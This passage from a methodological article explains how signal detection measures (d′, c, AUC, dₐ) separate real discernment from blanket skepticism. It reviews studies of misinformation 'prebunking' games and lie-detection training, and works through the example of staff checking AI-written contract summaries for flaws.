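| | Before the game | After the game | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A first, then set B | 4.77 | 4.50 | −0.27 |
| Set B first, then set A | 4.36 | 4.68 | +0.32 |
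| Everyone | 4.58 | 4.58 | 0.00 |

The game would have seemed to lower people's trust in true news if everyone had taken set A first, and to raise it if everyone had taken set A second.

A study in India lacked this safeguard. Iyengar, Gupta and Priya (2023), in *Inoculation against conspiracy theories*, had 1,002 adults from Indian universities rate two true and six false Indian headlines, play *Bad News*, and then rate eight different headlines. Every participant saw the two sets in the same order, and there was no untreated group. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed the ratings, they found that discrimination had improved by 0.45 standard deviations (Cohen's d). They had not found such a convincing gain in their other reanalyses of the game. They suggested that the game might work better for Indians than for the Western participants of other studies, that the second set might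 have been easier, or that the result might be a fluke.

Seabrooke and colleagues tested the first two explanations by repeating the experiment with 150 Indian participants recruited online. They used the same headlines, but 74 people saw the sets in the original order and 76 in reverse. Discrimination did not improve. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it (p = .63). The Bayes factor was 0.10, so the data were about ten times more likely if the game had no effect than if it had one. Response bias did not change significantly either (p = .22).

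Seabrooke and colleagues' result casts doubt on the original finding but doesn't explain it. If an easier second set had produced the original gain, the 74 people who saw the sets in the original order should have improved too, and the other 76 should have got worse. Neither group's discrimination changed noticeably. Other differences between the studies may have mattered. For example, Iyengar and colleagues recruited through local colleges, and the headlines were older by the time of the second study.

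The new study was also limited. It had a 95 percent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.30 standard deviations, so it would probably have detected one of the original size, but it could easily have missed a much smaller one. Each test still had only two true headlines, so at any cutoff a participant could accept none, half or all of them. And without an untreated group, fatigue could have cancelled out a real benefit, because counterbalancing corrects for differences between the sets but not for changes over time.

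### Flaws the course did not cover

A course that teaches staff to spot invented clauses may not help them spot other flaws. If invented clauses are the only flaws in the test, the firm will overestimate how much the staff have learned. The test should also include flaws that the course never mentioned, such as a wrong date or a missing exception, and the firm should calculate the hit rate for each kind separately.

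Roozenbeek and colleagues' two experiments suggest how large the difference can be. Players' ratings of false posts that used the manipulation techniques taught in the game fell by 0.37 standard deviations, while their ratings of false headlines that did not use those techniques fell by only 0.10. The comparison is rough because participants rated reliability in the first experiment and accuracy in the second, and the items differed in other ways.

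The accurate summaries need the same care. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham note that reputable newspapers also use emotional and polarizing language, so readers who have learned to look for it may reject true stories. Some real contracts also contain strange clauses. If the test includes accurate summaries of these contracts, a course that merely teaches staff to distrust strange clauses will increase false alarms on those summaries.

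### What participants know and how they answer

Participants will guess how many of the outputs are flawed unless the researchers tell them, and the guess affects where they set their criterion for flagging one. Consider an overseer with a d′ of 1.1 who thinks misses and false alarms are equally bad. If she believes half the summaries are flawed, her best criterion is 0. If she assumes 5 percent are, as in her normal work, her best criterion is about 2.7, and she will catch fewer than 2 percent of the flawed ones.

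People may also revise their guess about how many items are false during the study. When most items are false, participants can gradually learn that "false" is usually the right answer, and so look more skeptical on the second test regardless of the intervention. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham raise this as a possible explanation for some of the shifts after *Bad News*. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Tetris players in Basol and colleagues' 2020 study rated the same mostly false set of posts and showed no significant shift. Telling both groups that half of the items are flawed removes most of the guesswork, so a changed belief about the base rate is a less likely cause of any remaining shift in c.

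Participants should accept or reject each summary and rate their confidence, as Chen and colleagues' models did on a scale from 0 to 100. The decisions show how suspicious a person must be before she rejects a summary, which ratings alone don't reveal. The ratings supply the further points needed to draw her ROC curve.

### The score for always accepting

If 75 percent of the AI's summaries are sound, an employee who accepts every one without reading it is right 75 percent of the time, but her sensitivity (d′) is zero. The overseer from the earlier sections would also be right 75 percent of the time, rejecting 15 of 25 flawed summaries and accepting 60 of 75 sound ones, but her d′ is 1.10.

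Any report of accuracy should therefore also give the score for always accepting. Even d′ can be too high for the employee who accepts everything. With 25 flawed and 75 sound summaries, her d′ is about 0.4 after a common correction for rates of zero. This is another reason to use equal numbers of each, which would make her d′ exactly 0 after the same correction.

Benk and Miller observe that studies of AI assistance often also measure agreement with the AI. Agreement is hard to interpret when the person would have reached the same answer alone, so *Beyond AI advice* counts only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's. It scores accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. This method requires either having people answer before they see the advice or adding a separate group that works without it. It is better suited to diagnosis than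 to checking summaries, since few people would write their own summary first.

### How many judgments

Suppose the firm's staff start with a d′ of 1.1 and the firm wants to detect a gain of 0.3. For the overseer in the example, that would mean catching about 66 of 100 flawed outputs instead of 60, and wrongly rejecting about 16 of 100 sound ones instead of 20. If a group makes n judgments of flawed outputs and n of sound ones, the standard error of its d′ is about 1.91 ÷ √n. The standard error of the difference between two such groups is about 2.70 ÷ √n.

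For a study to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5 percent level, the true gain must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving 0.3 = 2.8 × 2.70 ÷ √n gives an n of roughly 640. The trained and untreated groups must therefore each make about 640 judgments of flawed outputs and 640 of sound ones. If each person judges 20 of each kind, each group needs 32 people.

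The figure of 32 people in each group is a minimum, because it assumes that all the judgments are independent. Some people are better at the task than others, and if their true d′ varies with a standard deviation of 0.4, the firm needs about 60 in each group. Even if each person judged unlimited summaries, it would still need 28. Testing people before the intervention can reduce these numbers, because the analysis can then adjust for how good each person was at the start.

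The choice of items also adds uncertainty. Suppose the course's effect on how wrong a summary looks varies between summaries with a standard deviation of 0.3. With two flawed and two sound summaries, the resulting standard error is 0.3 however many people take part, which is as large as the gain the firm is looking for. With 20 of each, it is just under 0.1. The analysis also has to account for this variation. Guay and colleagues describe a common method that adjusts for repeated judgments by the same person and of the same headline. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 judgments but clustered their uncertainty estimates by the 19 tasks.

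A shift in the criterion is easier to detect than a change in sensitivity, because the standard error of c is half that of d′. Detecting a shift of 0.3 in c takes only about 160 judgments of each kind per group, before the same allowances. If a course changes both measures by 0.3, a study with a few hundred judgments may well find a significant shift in c but no significant change in d′. The firm should check whether the confidence interval for the change in d′ includes a gain large enough to matter before concluding that the course only made people suspicious.

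## Calculating the measures and knowing when they mislead

Suppose the law firm has run its study. The 32 people who took the course and the 32 who didn't have each judged 20 flawed and 20 sound summaries, for a total of 2,560 decisions. The firm now has to use these decisions to judge whether the course worked.

### From counts to d′ and c

The calculation starts with each person's hit rate and false-alarm rate. One employee rejected all 20 flawed summaries and 3 of the 20 sound ones, so her hit rate is 1, which has no z value. The usual remedy is the *log-linear correction*, which adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of flawed and sound summaries. Her rates become 20.5 ÷ 21 = 0.976 and 3.5 ÷ 21 = 0.167, which give a d′ of 1.98 + 0.97 = 2.95 and a c of −0.51.

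The firm should correct everyone's counts, not just the extreme ones, so that all scores are comparable. The correction lowers ordinary scores slightly. Someone with 12 hits out of 20 and 4 false alarms out of 20 gets a d′ of 1.03 instead of 1.10. The correction also caps scores at a level that depends on the length of the test. A person who makes no mistakes scores 3.96 with 20 summaries of each kind, but only 2.77 with five of each. If the second test were longer than the first, the best employees would seem to improve for that reason alone.

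One person's scores are very uncertain. If H and F are the two rates, and φ is the height of the bell curve at the matching z value, the standard error of d′ is the square root of

H(1 − H) ÷ (number flawed × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) ÷ (number sound × φ(z(F))²)

For someone who rejects 12 of 20 flawed summaries and 4 of 20 sound ones, the standard error of d′ is 0.43. The 95 percent interval for her d′ runs from about 0.26 to 1.93, and for her c from −0.12 to 0.71. The firm can't tell from 40 summaries whether she is nearly guessing or very good. Even these intervals may be too narrow. Hautus, van Hout and colleagues tested how well people could detect orange essence and reported their finding in *Observed discriminability is more variable than predicted by signal detection theory*.

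Adding up everyone's counts to calculate a single d′ for the group can be badly misleading. Suppose two employees both have a d′ of 2, but one leans strongly toward accepting (c = 1) and the other toward rejecting (c = −1). Their hit rates average 74 percent and their false-alarm rates 26 percent, which gives a d′ of only 1.28. If both moved to the midpoint after reading a memo, the group's d′ would rise to 2, though neither would be any better at spotting flaws.

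### One model for all the decisions

Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, describe a similar problem in research on lie detection. Researchers there often average each person's judgments and then run separate tests on accuracy, bias, d′ and c. The tutorial recommends fitting one *multilevel model* to the individual judgments instead. For the law firm, the model would be

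z(probability of rejecting) = b₀ + b₁ × flawed + b₂ × trained + b₃ × flawed × trained + person effects + summary effects

Here "flawed" is +½ for a flawed summary and −½ for a sound one, and "trained" is 1 for people who took the course and 0 for the others. Statisticians call this a *probit* model because it works on the z scale. With this coding, b₁ is the untrained group's d′ and b₀ is their −c. The course changes d′ by b₃ and c by −b₂. If the course worked like intervention A in the first section, b₃ would be about 0.86 and b₂ about zero. If it worked like intervention B, b₃ would be about zero and b₂ about 0.4.

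The person effects give each employee her own leaning and her own d′. The summary effects let summaries differ in how suspicious they look and in how much the course changes that. Leaving out the summary effects would make the intervals too narrow, because the firm wants to know about future summaries and not just these 40. The model can also handle rates of 0 and 1, because it estimates each person's scores partly from everyone else's. *A tutorial for deception detection analysis* (Vuorre and Zloteanu, 2023), a computational notebook, provides code for fitting such models in the statistical language R.

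The model usually gives a somewhat larger d′ than the simple formula, so the firm shouldn't compare the two. In the simple formula, differences between summaries widen the humps. The model removes those differences and measures d′ against the remaining noise. If the summaries vary in suspiciousness with a standard deviation of 0.5, a d′ of 1.10 by the simple formula becomes about 1.23 in the model.

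The effects on d′ and c need to be read together. Suppose the course makes flawed summaries look worse and changes nothing else, so that staff catch 75 percent of them instead of 60 and still reject 20 percent of the sound ones. d′ rises from 1.10 to 1.52, but c also falls, from 0.29 to 0.08. c falls because the midpoint between the humps, where c is zero, has moved, even though staff are no more suspicious of sound summaries than before. Converting the results back into hit and false-alarm rates makes this easy to see.

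### Scores that mix discernment with caution

Many studies report simpler scores, most commonly the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 1.5. If her c is 0, she rejects 77 percent of flawed outputs and 23 percent of sound ones, a difference of 0.55. If her c is 1, she rejects 40 percent of flawed outputs and 4 percent of sound ones, a difference of 0.36. A warning that moved a too-trusting overseer's c from 1 to 0 would raise this "discernment" score by half, even though her d′ would still be 1.5.

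Percent correct on an even split has the same defect because it is a rescaled version of that difference. In this example, it would rise from 68 to 77. The defect matters little when people's criteria are similar. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of 14 lie-detection experiments with 32,776 judgments, found that percent correct and sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated. But an intervention may shift the criterion a lot, in which case a correlation from other studies doesn't show that percent correct is reliable.

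*Precision*, the share of rejected outputs that really are flawed, also depends on the base rate. For the overseer who catches 60 percent of flawed outputs and rejects 20 percent of sound ones, precision is 75 percent if half the outputs are flawed and 14 percent if one in 20 is. Precision is useful for planning a second reviewer's workload, but it doesn't describe the overseer's ability. Machine-learning engineers often combine precision with the hit rate in an average called the *F1 score*, which leaves out the sound outputs she accepts. With an even split, her F1 score is 0.67, the same as that of someone who rejects everything without reading it. Intervention B, which only made people reject more, would raise hers to 0.72.

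### The dispute over rating differences

Many studies of news instead measure discernment as the difference between mean ratings of true and false items. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, argue that this measure doesn't separate how people judge an item from how they use the scale. As an example, Higham describes marking undergraduate essays in Canada, where he gave an average of about 70 percent. When he moved to Britain, where 70 is a first-class mark, he re-marked his first batch to average about 62, although his opinion of the essays hadn't changed.

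To show how much this matters, Higham and his colleagues modeled readers who rate headlines for truth from 1 to 7. In their model, the distributions for true and false headlines are always one standard deviation apart, so discernment is constant.

| How readers use the scale | Mean rating, true | Mean rating, false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs spread evenly | 4.50 | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| Cutoffs shifted toward calling things false | 2.75 | 1.56 | 1.18 |
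| Mostly 1s and 7s | 5.09 | 2.91 | 2.18 |

Readers who prefer the ends of the scale appear to have more than twice the discernment of readers who use the whole scale. The AUC, which depends only on the order of the ratings, varied by 0.019 across the three cases.

The same thing can happen with real data. In one of the *Bad News* experiments by Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, players rated both true and false posts lower after the game, but the drop was larger for false posts, so discernment improved as measured by the difference in means. Higham and colleagues reanalyzed the ratings of 1,216 players and found that the AUC had barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.83 (p = .45), while the measure of response bias showed a clear shift toward calling posts false.

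Slightly earlier, Guay and colleagues made the best-known case for difference scores. They focus on results, meaning how much more people believe true content than false content. They also check true and false items separately, because an intervention that raises belief in everything can change the score by the same amount as one that lowers belief in everything. They accept that a ratio may suit some questions better than a difference.

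Their argument is sound when the responses are decisions with consequences. The overseer who moved from a c of 1 to a c of 0 made more correct decisions on an even mix of outputs, and an employer may care only about that. The argument is weaker for ratings that nobody acts on, since a preference for 1s and 7s then has no consequences. You also can't tell from the score whether people have learned to judge better, which is what readers usually take "improved discernment" to mean. Altay and Pfänder, whose meta-analysis of news judgments relied largely on rating differences, now say that such measures conflate sensitivity with response bias. They plan to reassess the research on misinformation interventions using signal detection theory.

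### Humps of different widths

The formula for d′ can mislead because it assumes that the two humps are equally wide. Flawed outputs may well vary more than sound ones, since some flaws are glaring and others nearly invisible. Suppose the center of the flawed hump is 1.5 above that of the sound hump, and the flawed hump is 1.25 times as wide. An overseer who draws her line 1 above the center of the sound hump catches 66 percent of flawed outputs and rejects 16 percent of sound ones, so her d′ is 1.4. After a warning, she lowers the line to the center of the sound hump. She now catches 88 percent and rejects 50 percent, so her d′ is 1.2. The warning appears to have harmed her discernment, but only her line has moved. If sound outputs varied more than flawed ones, the same warning would seem to have improved her discernment.

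A measure called d-sub-a (dₐ) allows for this. It is the distance between the two centers divided by a kind of average of the two widths (the root mean square). If s is the width of the sound hump divided by the width of the flawed one,

dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

In the example, s is 0.8, and dₐ is 1.33 both before and after the warning. When the widths are equal, s is 1 and dₐ equals d′.

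In tests of memory for words, s averages about 0.8. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, measured how often that misleads researchers. They gave 960 people two memory tests of equal difficulty. They implied that about 30 percent of the words would be old before one test and about 70 percent before the other, but half were old in both. People said "old" more often when they expected more old words, but they were no better at telling old words from new. The researchers then randomly divided the participants into many small "experiments" and counted how often each measure showed a significant difference in sensitivity. A valid measure should do so about 5 percent of the time.

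| People per experiment | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | d′ | dₐ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14% | 13% | 5% |
| 48 | 27% | 24% | 6% |
| 96 | 52% | 45% | 9% |
| 192 | 86% | 79% | 15% |

Larger samples made matters worse, because they make it easier to detect a small bias in the measure as well as a real effect. Levi and colleagues conclude that dₐ is valid, which is a generous reading of the bottom row. They attribute the excess to rough estimates of s for each person, and suggest a stricter significance threshold for large samples and more judgments per person. They have not yet shown how well dₐ detects real differences. Even so, dₐ did far better than d′. The value of s may not be 0.8 for AI outputs, so the law firm would have to estimate it.

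That requires graded ratings. If staff only accept or reject, each person gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, which the model converts into two other numbers, d′ and c. The model fits any such data perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the model is right. A second pair of rates after the course doesn't show whether it is right either, because the warned overseer's two pairs fit both a person with equal humps who became less discerning and a person with unequal humps who only moved her line.

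A six-point confidence scale gives up to five pairs of rates per person. If the humps are bell-shaped, plotting the z values of each pair against each other should give roughly a straight line, whose slope estimates s. Levi and colleagues needed at least three points per person, so they excluded 269 people who used too few of the ratings. The firm should therefore encourage staff to use the whole scale.

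Ratings also make the AUC worth calculating, because they give several points on the ROC curve. The common method joins these points with straight lines, which misses some of the area if the true ROC is curved. With only one point, the result equals percent correct on an even split. The overseer with a d′ of 1.5 would then get an AUC of 0.77 or 0.68, depending on her criterion, when the true figure is 0.86. The shortfall becomes small with more points spread along the curve.

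### Readier to reject, or seeing more to reject

If the course leaves d′ unchanged and moves c toward rejecting by 0.4, better measures can't show which of two changes caused the shift. Staff may have moved their line, so that they now reject summaries that look only mildly wrong. Or the line may have stayed where it was while every summary, sound or flawed, came to look more wrong. Decisions depend only on the distance between the line and the humps, so the hit and false-alarm rates are the same in both cases. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham call the second possibility a "dual distribution shift". They raise it as a possible explanation for the effects of fake-news games, and note that the two kinds of shift may also occur together.

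The cause matters to the firm because it affects the remedy. If the course only convinced staff that the AI is careless, telling them the true error rate might undo the effect. If it taught them to distrust strange clauses, which some real contracts contain, telling them to relax would make them reject less, but they would still be suspicious of the wrong things.

The most promising way to separate the two is to vary whether a summary contains the cue that the course taught. Suppose half of the sound summaries contain a strange clause, staff rejected 20 percent of both halves before the course, and the overall rate rises to 34 percent afterward. If staff have moved their line, the rate should be about 34 percent in both halves. If they have learned to distrust strange clauses, it might rise to 48 percent in the half that contains them and stay at 20 percent in the other.

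Staff could also make a forced choice between two sound summaries, only one of which has a strange clause. This choice doesn't depend on where they draw the line, so a new preference for the plainer summary would suggest that the evidence itself looks different to them. Asking them to mark what is wrong would show whether they have begun to find imaginary flaws. Asking how many of the summaries they think are flawed would show whether their opinion of the AI has changed, which would be a reason to move the line.

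None of this would detect a shift that made every summary look worse by the same amount. Models of response times can help somewhat, because people who start out inclined to reject tend to reject quickly, but these models rely on their own assumptions.

### Twenty-seven expert teams and seven data sets

Separating sensitivity from bias is hard even for specialists. In *Assessing Theoretical Conclusions With Blinded Inference to Investigate a Potential Inference Crisis*, Starns, Cataldo and colleagues (2019) sent seven data sets to memory researchers and asked what had differed between the two groups in each. The data came from an experiment in which 459 people studied words and later tried to recognize them. Some people saw each word more often than others did, which improves discrimination. Some were told to be especially careful to avoid misses and others to avoid false alarms, which shifts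 the criterion. In each data set, the groups differed in one of these ways, in both or in neither.

Twenty-seven teams replied, and their lead researchers averaged almost 15 years of experience since their doctorates. The teams estimated the probability that discrimination had been manipulated in each data set, and 68 percent of their answers were on the correct side of 50 percent. For some data sets, the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. On a score that penalizes confident mistakes, about a third of the teams did worse than they would have by answering 50 percent every time.

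Two of the data sets show why the task was hard. In one, both groups had seen each word three times and only the instructions differed. The average hit rates were 87 and 88 percent, but the false-alarm rates were 24 and 13 percent. Those averages give d′ values of about 1.85 and 2.30, which looks like a real improvement. In the other, one group had seen the words once and the other group twice, yet the gap in d′ was only about 0.14. With roughly 25 people in each group, chance differences between people can outweigh a real effect.

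But chance doesn't explain all the errors. Starns and colleagues simulated data from a signal detection model and analyzed them with measures that match the model. This procedure gave at least five correct answers out of seven in 90 percent of simulations, and six on the real data. Nearly half of the teams got fewer than five. No method of analysis was clearly to blame, since teams using the same technique ranked at both the top and the bottom. Fourteen teams tried again with confidence ratings, and the largest changes were for the worse. The ratings are still needed to estimate the widths of the humps, but they don't ensure a sound analysis.

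The study covers one kind of memory task, and the law firm has the advantage of knowing who took the course, but the firm could easily use the same idea. Before looking at its results, the firm could simulate data in which the course improves discernment, only increases caution, or does nothing, and check how often its analysis gives the right answer. A second analyst could work on the real data without knowing which group was trained.

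### Reading the results

Suppose the firm finds a gain in d′ of 0.15, with a 95 percent interval from −0.06 to 0.36. The gain is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes the 0.3 that the firm hoped for, so the result is not evidence that the intervention has no effect. To rule out a worthwhile gain, the whole interval has to lie below 0.3.

Bayes factors can also distinguish evidence of no effect from inconclusive data, although they depend on the effect sizes the analyst considers plausible beforehand. Two reanalyses of *Bad News* found no significant change in AUC. In one, the data were 25 times more likely if the game had no effect than if it had one, which is strong evidence of no effect. In the other, where the AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.78, the data were only about twice as likely if the game had no effect, which is inconclusive.

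The table applies only if the comparison with an untreated group is fair. "Clear" means the interval excludes zero, and "ruled out" means it excludes any change large enough to matter.

| Change in d′ | Change in c | Likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rise | Ruled out | Better discernment | Whether dₐ or AUC agrees, and whether the gain extends to flaws the training didn't cover |
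| Clear rise | Clear shift toward rejecting | Better discernment, perhaps with added caution | False-alarm rate: if it is unchanged, flawed outputs may simply look worse |
| Ruled out | Clear shift toward rejecting | Blanket skepticism | Whether people moved their line or all outputs look more suspect |
| Ruled out | Clear shift toward accepting | More trust in everything | Whether people were too suspicious to begin with |
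| Clear fall | Clear shift toward rejecting | Worse discernment, or humps of unequal width | dₐ or AUC from graded ratings |
| No significant change, wide interval | Clear shift toward rejecting | More rejection, effect on discernment unknown | More people and more outputs |
| No significant change, wide interval | No significant change, wide interval | No conclusion | More people and more outputs |
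| Ruled out | Ruled out | No effect worth having on average | Whether some people improved while others got worse |

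## Training people to spot false news and lies

Training can make people catch more lies simply by making them more suspicious. Psychologists found this problem in lie detection before researchers encountered it with false news. In *He's Guilty!* (2002), Meissner and Kassin reported that training made people more likely to see deceit but did not make their judgments more accurate. A detective with that training accuses more liars, but also more truthful people.

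Later evidence was more favorable to training. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch and colleagues, 2016) pooled experiments and found a modest average gain in accuracy. Trained people recognized more lies but hardly any more true statements. If they catch more lies without mistaking more true statements for lies, they have become better at telling the two apart, and also somewhat more likely to say "lie".

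Rival teams have applied signal detection theory to the same kind of training in spotting false news and reached opposite conclusions.

### What the games and videos teach

*Bad News* takes about 15 minutes. The player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. At each step, the player chooses a post, and the game rewards manipulative choices. The Pulitzer Center describes one example, in which a fake "Joe Bideñ" announces that he is renaming Canada. Players earn a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarizing groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. *Go Viral!* takes about five minutes and covers three techniques used in misinformation about COVID-19.

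Inoculation videos teach similar lessons, but people only have to watch. For example, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) developed six videos about manipulation tactics and logical fallacies in *Tune in to the prebunking network!* Researchers call both kinds of training *prebunking* because they prepare people before they see misinformation. Teaching people to recognize techniques is appealing because the same technique can recur in thousands of stories that no fact-checker has looked at.

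Early evaluations mostly measured whether people believed false posts less after training, and some still do. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 85,373 participants, focuses on how credible people find misleading content and how likely they are to share it. Those outcomes can't distinguish discernment from blanket skepticism, however large the sample.

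### Eight groups of players

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked for studies of such games that had collected ratings of both true and false items, and found five papers with usable data. Four tested *Bad News*: Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), Basol et al. (2020), Roozenbeek et al. (2020), and Maertens et al. (2021). The fifth, Basol et al. (2021), tested *Go Viral!*.

For each player, the reanalysis calculated the AUC and an index of bias that runs from −1 (calling everything true) to 1 (calling everything false). The last two columns of the table give the changes in both, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

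| Experiment | Players | AUC before and after | Gain in discrimination | Shift toward "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Basol, 2020 | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Roozenbeek, 2020, set A | 480 | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Roozenbeek, 2020, set B | 480 | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Maertens, 2021, first experiment | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.40 |
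| Maertens, 2021, second experiment | 54 | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Basol, 2021, first study (*Go Viral!*) | 1,771 | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Basol, 2021, second study (*Go Viral!*) | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

The figures for Maertens and for the second *Go Viral!* study combine several later tests and come from converting a different statistic, so they aren't comparable with the others. In the first Maertens row, for example, the gain is 0.12 even though the average AUC didn't change.

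The 2020 study by Basol and colleagues shows the pattern most clearly. The players' gain in discrimination was small and not significant (p = .36), and the data were about six times more likely if the game had no effect on discrimination than if it had one. The players' shift toward answering "false" was much larger and highly significant. People who played Tetris instead changed by only 0.05 and 0.12 on these two measures.

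The 2019 study has by far the most players, but its gain in discrimination is hard to trust because its two true headlines were too well known. Players gave true headlines the highest rating about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent in the 2020 study by Basol and colleagues.

The two rows for Roozenbeek's 2020 paper come from the same 480 people. Half of them rated set A before the game and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse. The reanalysis compared one half's ratings of set A before the game with the other half's ratings of set A afterwards, then did the same for set B. The shift toward "false" appeared only in set A, where true and false posts were harder to tell apart. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suggest that skepticism affects ratings more when people are unsure.

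The shift may not last. In the first experiment by Maertens and colleagues, players remained more skeptical 1, 5 and 13 weeks after the game, but the researchers tested them each time. In the second, the researchers tested players immediately after the game and not again until nine weeks later, when the shift was no longer significant. A temporary rise in suspicion does less harm than a lasting one, but a course has to be repeated if suspicion was the aim.

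Most of the test items in the *Bad News* studies were false, which may have added to the skepticism there. That can't explain the results for *Go Viral!*, whose tests contained equal numbers of true and false posts. In the second *Go Viral!* study, neither the *Go Viral!* players nor the Tetris players got better at discrimination right after the game, but the *Go Viral!* players became readier to call posts manipulative and the Tetris players did not. The large gain of 0.59 in the table arose because the test a week later used easier posts, which the Tetris players also found easier.

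When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham pooled the results, players improved in discrimination by 0.17 and untreated people by 0.09, a difference of 0.08 that was not significant (p = .61). Players also shifted toward answering "false" by 0.57, compared with 0.16 for untreated people, a significant difference of 0.41 (p = .012).

The title's claim that the games "do not improve discrimination" is stronger than the pooled comparison supports. The reported z value implies a 95 percent interval from about −0.2 to 0.4 for the difference of 0.08, so the games could have a useful effect that five papers with few control participants could not detect. The evidence that the games increase skepticism is much better.

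### Four student replications

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports replications by a group outside the original dispute, four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada. The teams randomly assigned 353 students to play *Bad News* or Tetris. Each team used 24 false posts and 8 true ones, updated for Canadian readers, compared with 18 false and 3 true in Basol's 2020 study.

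All four teams replicated Basol's main finding that *Bad News* lowers belief in false posts. But belief in true posts fell almost as much, by 0.51 standard deviations compared with 0.58 for false ones. The AUC didn't differ significantly between people who played *Bad News* and people who played Tetris, and a comparison after the games favored no effect by about eight to one. The *Bad News* players shifted much further toward calling posts false than the Tetris players did.

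These results agree with the reanalysis, and random assignment makes them more convincing than a comparison before and after the game. But the study could have missed a partial improvement. If the game had lowered belief in false posts by the observed amount and left belief in true posts unchanged, the comparison of mean ratings would have detected the difference only about half the time. Three-quarters of the posts were false, so some participants may also have learned to answer "false" more often. The Tetris group became slightly more skeptical too.

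Graham and colleagues also checked which posts lost the most credibility. The reanalysis had suggested that these would be the posts people were unsure about. In the student data, belief instead fell most for posts that people had initially thought were true, including true posts they had been fairly sure about. High ratings have more room to fall, which could explain some of this, but the players still came to doubt some things they had been right to believe.

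### The reply

The main defense of inoculation is *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote it, helped to create *Bad News*. The paper reanalyzes 33 inoculation experiments, with 37,025 participants in total, using a hierarchical Bayesian model. This kind of model estimates the effect in each experiment together with the overall average, and pulls extreme results from small experiments toward that average.

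Simchon and colleagues found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news. They found no increase in response bias, meaning that participants "did not become more uniformly skeptical or credulous". In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis. The new paper's ROC curve bows further toward the top left along its whole length, so the improvement doesn't depend on where people draw the line between true and false.

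The reply is persuasive on discrimination. The gains in the table above are all positive, though most are small, as one would expect if inoculation had a slight benefit that most individual experiments were too small to detect. Pooling many experiments is the right way to look for such a benefit. The earlier reanalysis also covered only two games, so it can't show whether videos work.

Other evidence supports this. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, pooled 42 studies of games and other inoculations. On average, people found misinformation less credible after inoculation (by 0.36 standard deviations) and real information more credible (by 0.20). A general rise in suspicion would have lowered the credibility of both.

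In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, the inoculation about accuracy made people slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at recognizing false statements that favored delaying climate action. It had no meaningful effect on how well they judged true statements, whichever side those statements favored. This effect was also selective, but it came from an exploratory analysis.

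A study in Swedish schools may deserve more weight than critics have given it. Axelsson and colleagues tested 516 pupils before and after they played *Bad News*, and their average AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Seabrooke and colleagues call the improvement negligible because they list its effect size as 0.06. But a smaller rise in the 2019 study, from 0.88 to 0.91, corresponded to an effect size of 0.17. So 0.06 looks too low, especially since the rise was highly significant with only 516 pupils. The Swedish study had no control group, however, so the pupils could have improved for some other reason.

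A consistent improvement may still be small. Suppose training improves the AUC by 0.02, about a tenth of a standard deviation in these studies. The overseer from the first section, who caught 60 of 100 flawed outputs and rejected 20 of 100 sound ones, would now catch 62 of the flawed outputs and reject 19 of the sound ones. That would be worth having from a free 15-minute game, but employers shouldn't expect it to solve the problem.

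The finding on bias is harder to accept as a general rule. In the 2020 study by Basol and colleagues and in all the student replications, people randomly assigned to play *Bad News* became more skeptical than those assigned to play Tetris. An average across 33 experiments could show no shift even if some forms of training cause one. So the original version of *Bad News* may make people more distrustful even if inoculation as a whole does not.

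### A second pooled analysis

The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares many interventions at once through the control groups their experiments share. It uses raw data from 30 experiments, with a total sample of 30,530. According to its abstract, inoculation, media literacy training and an exercise called "writing letters to elders" did not improve discrimination, but made people more likely to judge information as false.

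The estimates below come from the supplement, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. Each compares an intervention with no intervention. Following the usual convention in news studies, a positive shift means people became more inclined to call items false.

| Intervention | Participants | Change in d′ | Shift in c toward "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.002 (−0.127 to 0.144) | 0.104 (0.008 to 0.212) |
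| Media literacy | 5,015 | 0.078 (−0.002 to 0.161) | 0.106 (0.049 to 0.157) |
| Letters to elders | 1,458 | 0.050 (−0.091 to 0.198) | 0.106 (0.016 to 0.201) |
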